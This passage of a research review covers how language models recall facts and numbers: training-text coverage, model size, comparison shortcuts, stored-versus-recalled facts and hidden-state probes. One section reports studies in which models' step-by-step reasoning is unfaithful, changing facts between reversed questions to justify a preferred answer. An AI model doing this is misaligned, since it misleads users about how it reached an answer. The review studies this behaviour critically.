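The models in both studies are now very old, but later work has found the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, an open model with public training text, at six points during training. The logarithm of a fact's frequency in that text strongly predicted whether the model could recall the fact, even early in training.

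### A formula for model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues combined coverage and model size in one formula in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026). They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the references. Their proxy for coverage was the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for energy to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas.

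An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, publisher or journal, and identifier with several databases. Matching details raised the score and contradictory ones lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a relevance rating to get the reference's quality, from 0 to 1. One of them co-founded the checking service, so the other four tested it against human reviewers. It agreed with 94.4% of the human ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real.

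The researchers fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is steepest in the middle, so extra coverage helps most when quality is near 0.5 and very little when it is near 0 or 1.

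For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in brackets is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, which gives a quality of 0.35. Ten times as many works add 0.46 to the sum and raise the quality from 0.35 to 0.46. The table gives the formula's predictions for other cases.

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
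| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Doubling a model's size adds 0.45 to the sum, about as much as a tenfold increase in coverage does. Making a model ten times as large has the same effect as increasing coverage about 1,600-fold.

Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic frequency raised this to 60%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had average scores of 0.32 and 0.05.

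According to the paper's abstract, the share explained rises to between 74% and 94% within a single family of models, such as Llama. These figures probably overstate the improvement. Each family's fit used only three to six model sizes and appears to relate each model's average score to its size, which removes the variation between topics. The corresponding figure for all 16 models is 79%, so looking within a family may improve the prediction much less than the abstract implies.

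Smith and colleagues explain the curve by superposition, the idea that a network stores more facts than it has independent dimensions. The facts overlap, so recalling one brings interference from others. Facts that appear often in training text leave a stronger signal, and larger models have more room, so their facts interfere less. On this account, a model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. The researchers acknowledge that their data fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

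Citation counts support the link with coverage, because frequently cited papers should also appear often in training text. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion, so the larger model could evidently recall less famous papers.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from a model with 1 billion parameters were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest average score, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention.

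The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that last topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the size of the models tested.

### From references to numbers

Smith and colleagues did not test numerical facts. The effect probably has the same direction for them, since models are more accurate on the birth years of more popular basketball players, but its size may be quite different.

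One reason is that a model asked for references can give the ten papers it recalls best. A topic with more papers has more famous ones to draw from, so the number of works measures the range of options as well as coverage. A question about Chad's unemployment rate, by contrast, requires one particular figure.

A model can estimate a number it has not stored, whereas a reference it invents is almost always wrong. So its relative error on an obscure shrew's weight may be small even if the training text never mentions that species. Coverage should matter most for values that differ unpredictably between similar entities, such as medal counts, and least for values that are easy to guess. Mallen and colleagues found something similar for non-numerical facts. On questions about which country something belongs to, accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity, probably because models can often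 guess the country from the name.

More coverage may even cause errors when values change. Large countries have more articles about their latest unemployment rate than small countries do, but also many more about their old rates. The formula has no term for this because the details of a published paper rarely change.

### What models write when they choose the facts

Two other recent studies used prompts that left open which facts a model would state. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to state everything they could about an entity and compared the statements with Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision was the share of a model's statements that these sources supported, and recall was the share of the facts in the sources that the model stated.

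They tested three models on entities at three levels of popularity, measured by the number of statements in Wikidata.

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
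| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 stated a larger share of the known facts about the most popular 5% of entities than about the two less popular groups. Their recall hardly differed between those two groups. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about equally poor in all three.

The fall in GPT-5.4's precision is harder to interpret. With 500 statements checked per group, a gap of about 6 points could arise by chance, and the actual gap was 6.8. The prompt also told models that there might be 50 to 100 or more facts about very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 about obscure ones. This may have led GPT-5.4 to include less reliable facts about famous subjects.

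A true statement also lowers precision if the sources do not mention it. In the study's main experiment, which covered 20 models, the sources contradicted only 7% of statements but neither supported nor contradicted another 44%. In the popularity test, Llama 4 Scout judged the statements of all three models, including its own, though a different model judged the main experiment.

Recall can be low for reasons other than low coverage. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 stated 22.2% of the known facts about animals, 20.7% of those about places and 13.5% of those about people. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to write about people even when it had information about them.

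In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects that article linked to, and so on. The researchers extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia if the subject had a page there.

Wikipedia supported 84.6% of the claims in articles two links away from Bush and 56.0% of those in articles six links away. Over the same distance, the share of subjects with a Wikipedia page fell from 92% to 51%, so the model was moving towards subjects with less coverage. (One link away, it supported 94.0% of claims, but there were only ten articles at that distance.) The share of claims that Wikipedia contradicted stayed at around 1%, while the share it neither supported nor contradicted rose from 14.4% to 43.0%.

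Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model did not become less truthful, and that the check could not verify what it knew about obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the same encyclopedia, concludes that a model's main failure is silence rather than error. Neither conclusion follows from these figures, because a claim that Wikipedia neither confirms nor refutes may still be false. For example, if GPT-5 mini invents the length of an obscure bridge and the bridge's Wikipedia page gives no length, the check cannot catch the mistake. Invented details may therefore be most common for obscure subjects, where they are hardest to refute.

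### Where popularity is a poor guide

In WorldBench, errors on country statistics were only weakly related to population and GDP. There is presumably far more text about large countries and large economies than about small ones, so these results do not fit a simple rule that more coverage means smaller errors.

Wealth per person predicted errors somewhat better, but it is a strange proxy for coverage. Luxembourg is much richer per person than India, yet India has a much larger economy and far more English text written about it. Models may do better on rich countries partly for reasons other than coverage, such as values that are easier to guess.

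A more basic problem is that training text can mention an entity often but rarely state a particular attribute. Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts of documents mentioning both a question's subject and its answer with simpler counts that required only one of the two. The simpler counts also correlated with accuracy across all questions, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. If hardly any text gives a famous gymnast's height, her fame may do little to help a model recall it.

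Some attributes are also harder to recall than others, and a single estimate of coverage for each entity cannot capture these differences. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found that an entity's popularity strongly predicted recall, but also that models did well on attributes involving countries and badly on those involving dates.

Counting documents for each attribute would solve this problem in principle, but it is especially hard with numbers. A search for documents that mention both Dante and Florence will find many about his birthplace. But a search for Nigeria and 4.1, meant to find the country's unemployment rate, will also find inflation rates, growth rates and football statistics, and it will miss articles that round unemployment to 4%. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that the frequency of a particular fact is hard to estimate even with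 full access to the training text.

Popular entities also tend to be larger, as Lehmann and colleagues noted about mountains, so a model could rank countries by population from their fame alone. Figures for large countries may also be more stable than those for a tiny island state, where a single factory closing can change the unemployment rate, so an old figure for a large country would be closer to the current one. A study that only compares popular and obscure entities cannot separate these effects from coverage.

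The choice of text used to measure coverage may not matter much. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents relevant to the same questions in five collections, including Wikipedia and large samples of the web. The rank correlations between the counts were all between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in public collections is therefore probably also rare in private training text, unless a developer has bought or created data on that subject.

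### Experiments that control the training text

To test whether training on relevant documents makes a model more accurate, Kandpal and colleagues grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents a large collection of web text contained, and chose 100 questions from each group. They then trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on the full collection and the other on the same collection without any documents relevant to the chosen questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first model had also done badly on them.

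The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also had less training overall, which may account for some of its lower accuracy. The experiment compares all the relevant documents with none, so it cannot show how much each additional document helps.

Experiments with invented facts allow more control. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including a date of birth. They then trained the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the rest. According to the summary in *Facts in Stats* (2025), the models could answer questions about the remaining people only if the biographies gave each fact in several wordings, and more variety helped considerably.

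When Allen-Zhu and Li instead mixed questions with the biographies from the start, the models answered over 85% of the test questions correctly, even when each person's biography came in only one wording.

Training on varied examples also helps models keep facts while they learn new ones. In one experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned twenty invented facts, one after another. Afterward, it correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 facts if it had learned each from varied examples, but 2.9% if it had learned them from repeated statements.

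However, rewording a statement may not be enough. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested models on 300 facts that appeared in their training text only as statements, never as requests. The test used a list format that the models had not seen in training. When all the other facts were also plain statements, the models got none of the 300 right. Writing 5% of the facts as requests, none of them among the 300, raised accuracy to 38.1%, and writing 20% as requests raised it to 74.4%. When reworded statements were added instead of the 5% of requests, accuracy was 0.3%.

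This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, because they also trained their models on questions about some of the people. Varied wording seems to help a model store a fact in a usable form, while examples of requests teach it how to respond to a question. Developers train commercial chatbots on many questions and answers, so learning how to respond is probably less of an obstacle for these models.

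The timing of mentions also matters. *Facts in Stats* describes a 2024 study in which researchers inserted fictional facts into a model's training text and tracked how likely the model was to produce them. Each mention raised that probability slightly, but the increase faded unless the fact appeared again.

A model may therefore learn a figure better from a smaller number of articles that state it in different ways than from a thousand identical copies of a table. This fits the suggestion by Afolabi and colleagues that models know few Nigerian statistics because most are in tables inside reports. But none of these experiments compared tables with prose, and all the experiments with invented facts used fairly small models or simple artificial text.

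### The language of the question

Coverage also differs between languages, and a model may recall a fact in one language but not in another. For instance, a model can correctly answer in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia but get it wrong in English or Swahili.

Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026), in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether 12 open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters were more accurate when asked about people in those people's own language. There is often more text about a person in that language. They chose 231 deceased public figures for each of nine languages, including Arabic and Russian, and asked about every person in all nine. To keep popularity equal, they matched the groups by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about each person.

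Asking questions in a person's own language did not reliably help. Arabic questions had the lowest scores on every attribute, even for people who spoke Arabic, and the models did substantially better on some facts about Arabic speakers when asked in English or German. The best language also varied by attribute, with Italian working best for places of birth and English and German for citizenship.

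For most attributes, the language of the question affected scores more than the language of the person did. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, particularly for occupations. A program scored those answers by how similar they were in meaning to the correct ones, and it may be stricter in some languages than in others.

Dates of birth were the only numerical facts in the test, and the models did very badly on them in every language. The exact date was right in 1.0% of answers, only the year and month in 1.2%, and only the year in 7.2%. With scores this low, the test can show little about how language affects recall of numbers. Models were less accurate on Nigerian statistics in Yorùbá than in English, which is better evidence that language matters.

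## Experiments that separate what a model has stored from what it answers

A model that gives the wrong unemployment rate for Chad may never have stored the right one, or it may have stored the rate but fail to recall it when a question uses unfamiliar words. A model that can state the rates for both Chad and Niger may still pick the wrong country when asked which rate is higher. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using document counts and page views, so they have designed experiments that test the same fact in more than one way.

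### Comparing two entities without using the numbers

Lehmann and colleagues asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models were versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Besides river lengths, the questions covered the populations of cities and countries, the heights of mountains and buildings, stadium capacities, university enrolments, social media followers, the heat of chilli peppers, and the atomic numbers of elements.

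For most attributes, the researchers chose about 1,000 of the most popular entities. They paired each with one entity from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half, so that the test contained both close and easy comparisons. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller, and each wording was used with the pair in both orders. The models had to reply with only a name.

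For every model, the numbers it gave put pairs in the right order substantially more often than its direct comparisons did. The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger models compared more accurately, but not always because they had stored more information. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave better-ordered numbers than some much larger models, yet their comparisons were worse. Asking a model of this kind for each value and sorting the list would therefore produce a better ranking than asking it to compare pairs.

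The scoring probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. For each value, the researchers kept the most confident of three answers, and if an answer contained several numbers, their program took the one closest to the true value. Comparison accuracy, by contrast, is an average over all 12 prompts. If a model leans towards whichever entity comes first, combining its answers from both orders would cancel some of its errors.

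### Separating fame, order and word association from knowledge

How well popularity predicts which of two things has the larger value depends on the attribute. In the test, the more popular of two countries had the larger population 68% of the time. The more popular of two chemical elements was the heavier one only 24% of the time, because the best-known elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, are light.

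To separate such shortcuts from knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues recorded the answers to four yes-or-no questions about every comparison:

- Is the larger entity also the more popular one?
- Does the prompt name the larger entity first?
- Does word association point to the larger entity?
- Do the model's own numbers put the two entities in the right order?

The researchers measured word association using word representations that place words from similar contexts close together. For rivers, they checked which name lay closer to words like "longest" than to words like "shortest". This cue is often wrong. For buildings, it picked the Red Fort in Delhi (33 metres) as taller than the Colonius tower in Cologne (266 metres).

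Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. For each wording of the prompt, the researchers counted the comparisons in the rarest combination and drew that many from each of the others. In this balanced set, fame points to the right entity in exactly half the comparisons, and the other three properties are evenly split within each half. If a model is more accurate when fame points to the right entity, none of those three can be the reason. Balancing leaves most comparisons unused. For countries, the balanced sets kept between 77 and 288 of about 4,700, so the results for countries alone are rough.

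The researchers expressed the effect of each property as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the property points to the right entity / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

Suppose a model compares the lengths of rivers in 1,200 pairs. In 600 of them the more famous river is longer, and the model gets 360 right, or 60%. In the other 600 the less famous river is longer, and it gets 300 right, or 50%. The risk ratio for fame is 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. A better model that scored 90% and 80% would have the same 10-point gap but a ratio of only 1.125, so comparing ratios between models is misleading.

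Order was the strongest shortcut in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to choose. For a model that is right half the time overall, a ratio of 2 means scoring about 67% in one order and 33% in the other. In most of the small and mid-sized models, order influenced answers more than the model's own numbers did. The influence of the numbers grew with model size, to a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models.

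Fame raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.25 when it favored the correct answer, and word association raised it by a factor of about 1.05 to 1.15. Both effects appeared in models of every size, but they are small enough that an unmeasured variable could partly explain them. If the fame effect is real, it causes a systematic error, so a ranking of cities built from such comparisons would tend to put tourist destinations too high and little-known industrial cities too low.

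Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choices from fame, word association and position alone. For the smallest models, these predictions were more accurate than predictions based on the models' own numbers. The largest models tended to follow their numbers when the two values were far enough apart for a rough estimate to settle the question, and to use shortcuts when the numbers were unreliable. The smallest models hardly distinguished between these situations, which helps to explain why their comparisons were so poor.

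### Reasoning before comparing, and larger models

Letting the three Qwen3 models reason before answering made their comparisons 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate. It also increased how often their choices agreed with their own numbers, by nearly as much. The effects of order, fame and word association became negligible in the two larger models, but order still had a large effect in the smallest.

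In many of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer to the comparison first and then supply numbers to support it. In others, the numbers differed from those the model gave when asked for them directly. For example, when asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis in the United States and 1,686 for Grand Colombier in France, which puts them in the wrong order. When it reasoned, it produced 1,482 and 1,547 and correctly chose Mount Davis as the lower one. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres, so its figure for Mount Davis was still about 500 metres too high.

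For larger models, the closest evidence comes from Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They gave 15 models, including some of the leading models of 2024 and 2025, 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair as contradictory if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on similar questions.

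The share of contradictory pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was much lower for models that reason at length before answering, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude became slightly less consistent when allowed to reason for longer, because it made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined.

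In one common pattern, a model changed the facts between the two questions, giving the same film different release dates, which made the answer to both appear to be yes, or both no. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret this as the model justifying an answer it already leaned towards, and they found traces of that lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that different wording might instead cause a model to recall different facts. In either case, a number in a model's reasoning may differ from the one it would give if asked directly.

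These results suggest that contradictions are rare in strong models that reason before answering. But the study measured a preference for yes or no, not the effect of fame, and the researchers removed obscure entities from the test. The study therefore does not show how often a large model would wrongly choose the better-known of two places, especially when it answers without reasoning.

### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

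Lehmann and colleagues count a number as known if the model can give it when asked. Calderon and colleagues look for facts that a model has stored but cannot give when asked. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without reasoning.

The test for stored facts gave the model the passage leading up to the answer. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question placed at the end of the passage. It did both without reasoning, to reduce the chance that it would work out the answer from other facts. The model attempted each task eight times, and a fact counted as stored if most of the gradable answers in at least one task were correct.

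The recall test left out the passage and used four questions. Two asked for the answer directly, in different wordings, and two gave the answer and asked what it referred to. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reversed one asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The model had to pass all four questions.

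GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Smaller models had stored far fewer. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Rare facts were much harder to recall, even when a model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. If this pattern also holds for other kinds of facts, strong models are less accurate on rare facts mostly because they have more trouble recalling them.

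The recall test is stricter than the storage test, because a model must answer all four recall questions correctly but needs to pass only one of the two storage tasks. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each task or question, it would pass at least one storage task 99.75% of the time but all four recall questions only 81% of the time. That would look like a large recall problem even though every task and question was equally easy. The true effect is smaller, because real results for the same fact are not independent, and it can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones.

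The passage may also help a model guess the answer. The researchers chose facts that should be hard to guess, but a passage about a band from Manchester still narrows down where it might have played. Running the same test on passages about events after a model's knowledge cutoff would show how often it can guess correctly from context alone.

In models designed for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, narrowing but not closing the gap. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

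The test covers only facts that do not change, so it provides little evidence about unemployment rates. Wikipedia is also probably in developers' training text, while a figure from a table in a Nigerian survey report is much more likely to be missing altogether.

### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

Reasoning helps models with comparisons, which need two values, but it also helps with questions about a single date, which have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off.

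One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain came at least partly from the extra computation a model performs as it produces more text. Too much filler did not help, and on the first set, accuracy over repeated attempts began to fall once the filler exceeded about 2,000 word pieces.

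One question was what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the reasoning contained no useful information. It also answered 2018 with filler of similar length.

The content of the reasoning matters too. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but did so after listing the earlier ones. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with the question while reasoning was off. These facts helped the model more than filler of the same length.

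Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to these related facts. They reached that conclusion by counting a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was correct. With a single attempt, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets of questions, only slightly more than the filler. Most users see one answer, so extra computation may matter more to them than the study's emphasis suggests.

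Related facts can also mislead a model if they are wrong. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the first set and 71.1% on the second. When at least one fact was wrong, the figures fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of mistake, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They fitted a line relating accuracy with a false fact to accuracy without one, and took its slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 as evidence of harm because they are below 1. The harm is plausible, but its size is uncertain because some of these accuracies rest on as few as ten attempts, and the resulting noise flattens a fitted line even when false facts have no effect.

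Reasoning models may also have room to improve at recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that telling such models to think step by step improved their answers to trivia questions, although they need no such instruction for mathematics. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall.

None of these experiments used a statistic that changes every quarter. The facts most closely related to such a statistic are its values for neighbouring quarters, which could easily lead a model to the wrong figure.

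### Reading estimates from a model's internal activity

In a study for the Bank of England, Buckmann and colleagues examined models' hidden states instead of their written answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state for every word or piece of a word. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that contains what the model has computed so far. Developers of commercial models do not usually give access to these states, so the study used open models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

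The data covered 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 American companies. For each statistic, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was".
2. They recorded the hidden state at the last word in layer 25 of 32. It consists of 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆.
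3. They used official figures for some of the counties to find weights that turn a hidden state into an estimate.
4. They applied these weights to the remaining counties and compared the estimates with the official figures.

The estimate is a weighted sum:

estimate = b₀ + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … + b₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

With more weights than counties, an ordinary regression could match the known figures perfectly and still fail on new ones. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

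Σ(official figure − estimate)² + α Σb²

The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also never put counties from the same state in both the training and the test data, so the regression couldn't score well just by learning which states have high values.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlations with the official figures for a selection of the statistics.

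| Statistic | Written answer | Regression on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| US counties: population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| US counties: unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| US counties: life expectancy | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| US counties: income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| US counties: share of mortgages 90 or more days in arrears | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| US counties: businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.69 |
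| EU regions: unemployment rate | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| EU regions: burglaries per 100,000 people | −0.43 | 0.55 |
| US companies: total assets | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| US companies: price-to-book ratio | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The regression had its largest advantage over the written answers on less common statistics. On familiar ones, such as population and unemployment, the written answers were about as good or better. For hospital beds in German districts, the model wrote the same figure every time, while the regression reached a correlation of 0.53. The regression often needed only a few examples. With 25 official figures to learn from, its average correlation was still 0.05 higher than that of the written answers.

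The regression had an advantage with both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, with correlations that were on average 0.16 higher on the counties and companies.

Reasoning improved the estimates less reliably. Qwen 2.5 and QwQ, a reasoning model built from it, each have 32 billion parameters. QwQ did much better on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 was weakest, but was not consistently better overall. For one county's mortgage arrears, its reasoning included two national averages and the local effects of a hurricane, which is closer to estimating than to recalling. QwQ typically wrote 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. The regression on Qwen 2.5's hidden states was more accurate than both models' written answers on most statistics.

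### Does the regression learn the statistic itself?

The regression may estimate a county's share of mortgages in arrears well even if the model never stored that statistic, because the regression also learns from official figures. If the hidden state encodes that a county is rural, poor and in the South, the regression can base its estimate on the figures for similar counties. A good estimate therefore doesn't show that the model has stored the share and fails to write it down, which is one possible reading of the study's subtitle, *LLMs know more than they say*.

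Several results favour this second explanation. Llama 3 had clearly stored the exact populations of many large counties, because it wrote them correctly, yet the regression did not reproduce them exactly. For companies, a prompt with only the name and the year worked as well on most statistics as one that named the statistic, so a general profile of each company was apparently enough. For regions, naming the statistic did help, so the hidden state there contains something more specific.

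Buckmann and colleagues also tested whether what the regression learns applies to statistics it was not trained on. They trained a small neural network on all but one of the statistics in a dataset, then used it to estimate the remaining one. Its estimates were usually worse than the language model's written answers. Training on British and European unemployment rates to estimate American ones also gave worse results than the written answers, on average. If the hidden states held all statistics in a common format, these estimates should have been much better. The hidden states could still hold each statistic in its own format, which these tests would not detect.

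Another version of the test used no official figures for the missing statistic. The researchers instead trained the network on the model's own written answers for that statistic and on official figures for the others. Its estimates had correlations 0.07 higher, on average, than the written answers. The hidden states therefore contain usable information that the answers leave out, though the network may only be smoothing away errors that vary from place to place and keeping the part of each answer that fits the region's general profile.

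That profile is still useful. When the researchers removed some county figures and estimated them from the other statistics, adding information from the hidden states reduced the average error by 14%. Buckmann and colleagues describe the source of this information as generalised knowledge of places and companies, and they do not assume, when filling gaps, that the model has seen the missing figures. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger one the subtitle suggests.

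The regression's rank correlations may also hide shrinkage, which ridge regression tends to cause.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) also used hidden states, but in a way that makes it harder for the added tool to supply the knowledge. They gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and artists' record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing.

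The researchers then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's outputs, such as the probability of writing the answer or of calling it true when asked. Another came from a simple classifier that used the model's hidden state for a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer was correct. They trained the classifier on other facts, mostly ones the model could already answer, and made sure the training examples did not reveal the answers to the test questions. Unlike the Bank of England's regression, which learns the typical value for each kind of county, this classifier has to learn a general sign of correctness that carries over to new facts.

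The measure of knowledge is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones made eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them got three pairs right, a score of 0.375, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". The classifier ranked all eight correctly.

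On average, the classifier's score was 40% higher than the best score based on outputs, though the gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases could be luck. Random scores would put the correct answer first about 9% of the time if there were only ten different wrong answers, but almost never if there were several hundred. A thousand attempts at a hard question probably produce far more than ten different wrong answers.

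Choosing the answer that the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them, so a larger obstacle was that the models often did not produce it at all. Gekhman and colleagues did not test numerical answers, but their method could be applied to them, for instance by having the classifier score 4.1%, 5.3% and 33.3% as possible unemployment rates for Nigeria in 2023.

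### What these designs establish that audits cannot

When a model gives a wrong number, an audit does not show whether the model never stored the figure, failed to recall it, or gave an answer that conflicts with figures it can produce. These experiments show that all three happen. A missing figure requires more training text or a search tool, while reasoning or a better question may be enough for a stored one.

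*NaijaFacts* would suit these experiments because most of its Nigerian answers come from one survey report. Researchers could give a model the report's text up to each figure and see whether it continues with the right number. They could repeat the test with a later report that the model cannot have read, to measure how often it succeeds by guessing. If the model did much better on the older report, it must have stored some of the figures that it gets wrong when asked. If it did equally badly on both, there would be little point in rewording the questions.

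## Whether models know how uncertain their numbers are

A wrong figure does less harm if it comes with a warning. A reader told that Chad's unemployment rate could be anywhere from 1% to 12% will probably look it up, but without that range, the model's figure for Chad looks as reliable as its figure for France. Such warnings are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right.

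### Ways to measure a model's uncertainty

The simplest way to find out how uncertain a model is about a number is to ask it for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, or for a full probability distribution. The wording of the prompt matters for quantities such as body mass, because the weights of individual snow leopards span a much wider range than a well-informed person would give for their average weight. In OpenEstimate, Renda and colleagues therefore told models to express uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals.

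Another way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how far the answers spread. The sampling temperature must be above zero, because at zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, however uncertain it is.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also read signals that never appear in the answer, such as hidden states or the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

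### Checking a model's 90% ranges

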